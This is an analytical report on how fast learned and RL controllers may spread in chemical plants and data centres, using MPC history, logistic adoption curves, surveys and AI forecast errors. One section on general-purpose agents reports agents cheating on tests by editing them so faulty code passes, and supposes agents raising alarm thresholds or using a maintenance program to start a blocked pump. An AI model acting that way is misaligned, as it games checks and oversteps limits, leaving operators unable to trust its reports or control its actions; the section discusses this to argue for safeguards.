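An advisory period can also leave the most important decisions untested. Suppose operators accept the 90 per cent of recommendations that resemble what they would have done anyway and reject the unfamiliar 10 per cent. The trial will go smoothly, but once the controller takes over, it will make changes that nobody has tried on the plant. Those changes may also produce most of its extra savings. Engineers should therefore record the rejected recommendations and try the harmless ones under supervision before they hand over control.

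A company with many similar data centres could settle the question by starting half of them with controllers that only give advice for the first six months, and the other half in closed loop with narrow limits. After a year, it could compare how often staff in each group had switched the controllers off.

### Trust in general-purpose agents

An operator can learn to trust a fan controller by watching what it does within its limits. With a general-purpose agent, the operator also has to know how the agent will act when a limit interferes with its task. Experience so far is discouraging, because developers and outside testers have caught agents working around restrictions and cheating on tests of their work. For example, an agent told to fix a faulty program may instead change the test so that the program passes.

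How often this happens varies between models, so a supplier could greatly change a product's behaviour by replacing the model inside it. Operators who had spent a year learning to trust the old model would have to start again with the new one.

An agent asked to reduce the number of alarms in a plant might raise the alarm thresholds, and one blocked from starting a pump might find a maintenance program that can start it. Written instructions are weak protection against either, which is another reason to put the limits in equipment that the agent cannot change. Staff also need to judge the agent's work from sensors and logs that it cannot alter.

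A supervised trial would catch the worst models but could easily miss the better ones. If an agent cheats in 1 per cent of tasks, the chance that 100 tasks include no cheating at all is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent

If it cheats in 10 per cent, the chance is about 1 in 38,000. Both figures hold only if the reviewers recognise cheating whenever it occurs.

Tests of agents on computer tasks don't show how often an agent would misbehave in a control room, where the tasks, tools and supervision would be different. They also reveal almost nothing about small trained controllers. The network that runs the fans in the Chinese data centre can only send 22 numbers to the equipment, so it can't get around a restriction, though it can still choose bad numbers. Surveys should have separate questions for the two kinds of system, because an operator could reasonably accept the fan controller and reject the agent.

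## How fast earlier control technology spread, and whether this is faster

Model predictive control (MPC) took about 20 years to become common in oil refineries, its best market, and longer to reach chemical plants. It has still not become the dominant method in ordinary buildings or in airliner flight controls. Learned controllers could spread faster, because a major supplier now ships them as a standard part of its plant control system and data-centre companies are building new sites. Public counts are too sparse to show whether learned controllers are already spreading faster.

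### MPC from 1973 to 1999

In *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, Qin and Badgwell (2003) date the oil company Shell's first use of model predictive control (MPC) to 1973. Shell's engineers did not present the details until 1979. In 1980 they reported that they had finished controllers on four catalytic crackers, which break heavy oil into lighter fuels, and were working on two more. By the end of 1999, suppliers had installed more than 4,600 MPC applications, over twice as many as Qin and Badgwell had counted about five years earlier.

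From one in 1973, the number of applications doubled about 12 times in 26 years, or once every 2.1 years on average. But the last doubling took four or five years, so extrapolating from the early pace would have overestimated later growth.

These counts are rough. Each supplier decided what counted as an application, so one entry could cover an entire chemical plant or an engine controller copied into thousands of cars. The total leaves out controllers that companies such as ExxonMobil and DuPont installed for themselves, and it doesn't show how many plants later switched their controllers off.

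Refining accounted for 67 per cent of the MPC applications that suppliers classified by industry. If the same share held for all applications, refineries had about 3,100, more than four for each of the roughly 700 refineries then in the world. Big refineries probably had most of them, but MPC was clearly common in the industry by then.

MPC spread because it let plants run closer to their limits, where they usually earn the most. Suppose a reactor must stay below 100 °C and earns more the hotter it runs. If its temperature varies with a standard deviation of 2 °C, a careful operator might aim three standard deviations below the limit, at 94 °C. A controller that halves the variation allows a target of 97 °C. If a learned controller then cut the remaining variation by a tenth, the target could rise by only another 0.3 °C. The plants where MPC works best therefore have the least to gain from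 replacing it.

Linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, which calculates the best response to random disturbances, dates from the early 1960s and had an early impact in aerospace. Despite its good theory, it had little impact on refineries and chemical works, because it generally ignored limits on valves and temperatures and needed an accurate model, which few plants could justify paying for. Qin and Badgwell suspect that culture mattered even more, because plant technicians and engineers either had never encountered LQG or thought it impractical. Many plant technicians and engineers today may likewise be unfamiliar with reinforcement learning (RL) or think it impractical.

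Even where MPC succeeded, it did not replace the older technology. IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) reports that single PID loops still dominate most process control, with MPC typically adjusting their setpoints. Aviation has hardly adopted MPC. Samad, Bauer and colleagues (2020) explain in *Industry Engagement with Control Research* that commercial aircraft still fly with PID loops, partly because certifying anything else takes so long.

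### Digital control systems and their replacement

Distributed control systems, the networks of digital controllers that run most large plants, date from the same period. Yokogawa launched its system, CENTUM, in 1975 and introduced a new generation in June 2025. It has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems, an average of about 600 a year.

It is harder to tell when such systems became common, because a supplier's running total does not show what share of plants had one. Qin and Badgwell's diagram of a typical processing plant, drawn around 2000, has a distributed control system at the bottom whether or not the plant uses MPC, so the change took at most 25 years, and perhaps much less.

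Plants tend to keep such a system once they have one. Samad and colleagues note that process plants and power stations can operate for decades, and that engineers rarely get to design controls from scratch. Whatever they add has to work with the sensors, networks and screens already there.

### The adoption curve and its speed limit

New technologies often spread along a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. If *s* is the share of sites that have adopted the technology by time *t*, then

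s = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the date on which the share reaches a half and *k* sets the speed. On this curve the odds of adoption, s ÷ (1 − s), grow by the same factor every year. The odds are 1 to 99 when 1 per cent of sites have adopted and 1 to 1 when half have, so they must grow 99-fold:

log₂(99) ≈ 6.6 doublings

While adoption is rare, the share and the odds are almost equal, so the early doubling time determines the rest of the curve.

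Replacement cycles can slow the steep middle part of the adoption curve. If owners change controllers only when they replace the whole control system, every 20 years, at most 5 per cent of sites can switch in any one year. A technology whose use doubles every two years reaches this limit when it has spread to 17 per cent of sites, and one that doubles every year reaches it at 8 per cent.

| Early doubling time | Years from 1% to 10% | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 50% with a 20-year replacement cycle |
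|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.5 | 6.6 | 11.5 |
| 2 years | 6.9 | 13.3 | 15.3 |
| 4 years | 13.8 | 26.5 | 26.5 |

The limit adds two years to the spread of a technology that doubles every two years, and almost five years to the spread of one that doubles every year. It makes no difference to the slowest technology, because its spread never requires more than 5 per cent of sites to switch in a year.

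The starting point matters too. A field in which 0.1 per cent of sites have learned control needs 3.3 more doublings to reach 1 per cent, and nobody knows which of those figures is closer for chemical plants today. The formula also assumes that every site eventually adopts learned control. If it is worthwhile at only 40 per cent of sites, it will never reach half of them, however fast it spreads.

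### Software that arrives with an upgrade

Yokogawa may have found a way around the replacement cycle. On 19 November 2026 it began selling a version of CENTUM with AI functions as standard, according to its announcement, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). One function is the kind of RL controller that runs the column at Yokkaichi. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written news summary, describes an "AI control block" that runs in the same field controller as the ordinary loops and that operators monitor from their usual screens, as they would a PID loop.

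A plant needs the new software version to use the block, but upgrading software is usually a much smaller job than replacing controllers. If plants upgraded every five years, 20 per cent of them could switch each year. Yearly doubling requires at most 17 per cent to switch in any year, so the upgrade cycle would not slow adoption.

The work of training a controller for each plant would then limit the spread. If CENTUM sales have been steady and each system lasts 20 years, about 12,000 are in service. If engineers could train and test controllers for 100 plants a year, they would need 60 years to reach half of them. If that number doubled every two years, they would need between nine and ten years. AI that builds simulators could increase this capacity more than any improvement in the controllers.

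### Testing for acceleration

The number of new installations each year would be the best evidence of acceleration, but hardly anyone publishes it. Suppose Yokkaichi's controller was the only one of its kind in chemical plants when it took over in January 2022. If the number has since doubled every two years, there are now five or six, and there will be 1,000 in 2042. If it has doubled every year, there are about 30 now and there will be 1,000 in 2032. The two paths reach 1,000 ten years apart but differ by only about 25 plants today. Public records show only one plant, but companies could easily be running 25 more without disclosing them.

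Other measures are easier to find but harder to interpret:

| Measure | Evidence | Faster than MPC? |
|---|---|---|
| From first closed-loop run to formal adoption | 14 months at Yokkaichi | Unclear, from a single case |
| From first closed-loop run to standard product | Under five years for Yokogawa's controller | Probably |
| Time to add the next controller | Days instead of months on the DIII-D fusion machine, but no second column announced by ENEOS Materials | Mixed |
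| Suppliers' orders and investment | New products and funding rounds | Unclear, because they include advisory software |
| New sites without old equipment | Data centres | Yes, if their owners choose it |

Shell, an oil company protecting an advantage, took six years to present its method in public. Yokogawa's progress from trial to product looks quick by comparison, but Yokogawa is a supplier and had strong reason to publicise its success.

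A second large supplier, Honeywell, is moving in the same direction. In June 2026 it introduced Experion Cognition, a product meant to run control rooms autonomously for the petrochemical company Borouge International (Hydrocarbon Processing, *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations*, 2026). The launch shows what Honeywell expects to sell, but we won't know how customers use the product until it has been in service for at least a year.

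Patents are an even weaker guide to adoption. Samad and colleagues found that the number of patents mentioning control systems grew 7.6-fold between 1998 and 2017, more than twice as fast as patents in general, but PID loops still dominated the process industries at the end of that period.

The best reason to expect faster adoption in data centres is how quickly new ones are being built. If the number of large data centres grew by 15 per cent a year and every new one used learned control, half of all sites would have it after five years, even if no existing site adopted it. If only a fifth of new sites used it, the share would be 10 per cent. In an industry whose number of plants grew by 2 per cent a year, the share would be only 9 per cent after five years, even if every new plant used it. These growth rates are illustrative, but the contrast would hold for other realistic rates. A slump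 in data-centre construction would therefore delay learned control, probably by more than a technical setback would.

### What companies and engineers expected

In 2020 the research firm Omdia surveyed more than 500 decision-makers in the process industries for Yokogawa. Yokogawa (2020) announced that 64 per cent of them expected fully autonomous operations by 2030. *The Outlook for the Shift to Industrial Autonomy* (Yokogawa, 2020) defines this as the highest of six levels, at which operations are completely autonomous and integrated with the supply chain. Only 1 per cent placed their companies at that level in 2020, and 19 per cent expected to reach it by 2023.

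On a logistic curve, a rise from 1 to 19 per cent in three years means doubling about every eight months, and a further rise to 64 per cent over the next seven years means doubling about every 2.4 years. The respondents therefore expected the fastest growth in the first three years, before most of them would have had time to replace a control system.

By Yokogawa's definition, the forecast for 2023 almost certainly failed, and the forecast for 2030 almost certainly will too. In 2026 the company introduced AI control of individual processes as a new feature, and one of its vice presidents reported that customers still had many control points that needed people.

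The 2030 forecast could still prove correct under a looser definition of autonomy. Yokogawa's *The Acceleration of Industrial Autonomy and Its Impact on Sustainable Manufacturing* reports that 51 per cent of respondents to a follow-up survey in 2021 said they were extending industrial autonomy across several sites or business functions. But only 29 per cent took the term to mean a system that needs little or no human intervention. Twice as many understood it as extensive automation that also assists people. In *Heading for industrial autonomy*, Marcel Kelder, a Yokogawa director, stresses that autonomous does not mean unmanned, and the article restates the forecast as operating "largely autonomously".

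Control specialists were more careful, though also optimistic about almost everything. In March 2018 the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) asked the 77 members of its industry committee which methods had a high impact in practice, and 66 replied. The results, as Samad and colleagues report them, include:

| Method | High impact in 2018 | High impact expected |
|---|---|---|
| PID control | 91% | 78% |
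| MPC | 62% | 85% |
| Intelligent control | 24% | 59% |
| Adaptive control | 18% | 44% |

"Intelligent control" is the field's usual label for methods such as neural networks and fuzzy logic, so it is the nearest category to learned control. The committee expected 14 of the 16 methods on its list to become more important. IFAC (2019) describes the survey as a measure of perceptions with a five-year outlook, which would end in 2023. Nobody can check the answers exactly without a repeat survey, but Yokkaichi's controller was just entering formal service that year, and few others were publicly known.

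### Whether surprises about AI carry over

Forecasts of what AI can do have instead been too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with the results. In a December 2024 survey, for example, AI researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

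Forecasts of adoption were also too low, but by much less. Most forecasters thought people would use AI for 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 per cent. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined 90 billion dollars in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed 100 billion in July. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

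We can compare these errors using the odds from the logistic curve. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 per cent by September. The odds were 33 times those implied by the prediction, an error of five doublings. The forecast for work tasks was off by about half a doubling. The comparison is a little unfair, because the work-task forecast had an earlier deadline and so less time to go wrong. Even so, it suggests that a large surprise in capability leads to a much smaller surprise in use. The surprise is probably smaller still in chemical plants, where trying a new system can mean waiting for a maintenance shutdown, than in offices, where a worker can try a chatbot at any time.

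The most aggressive forecasts overestimated the pace of progress even in AI itself. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario of very rapid progress. In February they found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they had described, and by July their preliminary figure was 75 per cent. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions. The only one that came true concerned capability: that AI would win a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Two of the four that failed concerned adoption: that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site selects the most prominent predictions and names no author, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the pattern.

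### The arguments for fast and slow adoption

Todd's explanation of the underestimates is the best argument for expecting learned control to spread quickly. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd set many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the new one didn't last. It lasted, so those forecasts were too low. Someone who forecasts industrial adoption from the history of MPC could be making the same mistake. In the 1980s, every controller needed scarce specialists to test the plant, fit a model and write the software. If AI now does most of that work, the shortage of specialists that slowed MPC will matter much less. Suppliers can already deliver the finished controller through a software upgrade.

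Samad and colleagues make the case for slow adoption. They wrote before the recent progress in AI, but they mostly described problems outside the software, such as installation and certification, which better AI does little to speed up. A carmaker can put one control program into hundreds of thousands of identical cars, but engineers have to tailor a controller to each chemical reactor or large building. Sensors often cost more to install than to buy, and harsh conditions make them expensive to maintain. A new controller must also work with old equipment and, in some industries, pass a long certification process.

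The disagreement is therefore about how much of the work at each site is engineering that AI can do. Installing another learned controller like the one tested in an Indiana house would take six days, four of them for sensors and connections, which supports those who expect slow spread. A modern chemical plant already has thousands of sensors connected to its control system, so modelling and testing would be a larger share of the work, and AI could save more of the total. Data centres also have the sensors, and their owners build many similar sites.

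On this evidence, a reasonable estimate of the doubling time for learned control is one to two years in data-centre cooling and two to three years in chemical plants. The estimate for chemical plants starts from MPC's average of 2.1 years. AI-assisted engineering and software upgrades should shorten that, but learned control has to compete with MPC, which had no earlier optimiser to compete with. In ordinary buildings, where each site saves little and often lacks sensors, the doubling time could well be four years. A public count of even 20 chemical plants with a year of closed-loop service would be a good reason to shorten the estimate for chemical plants.
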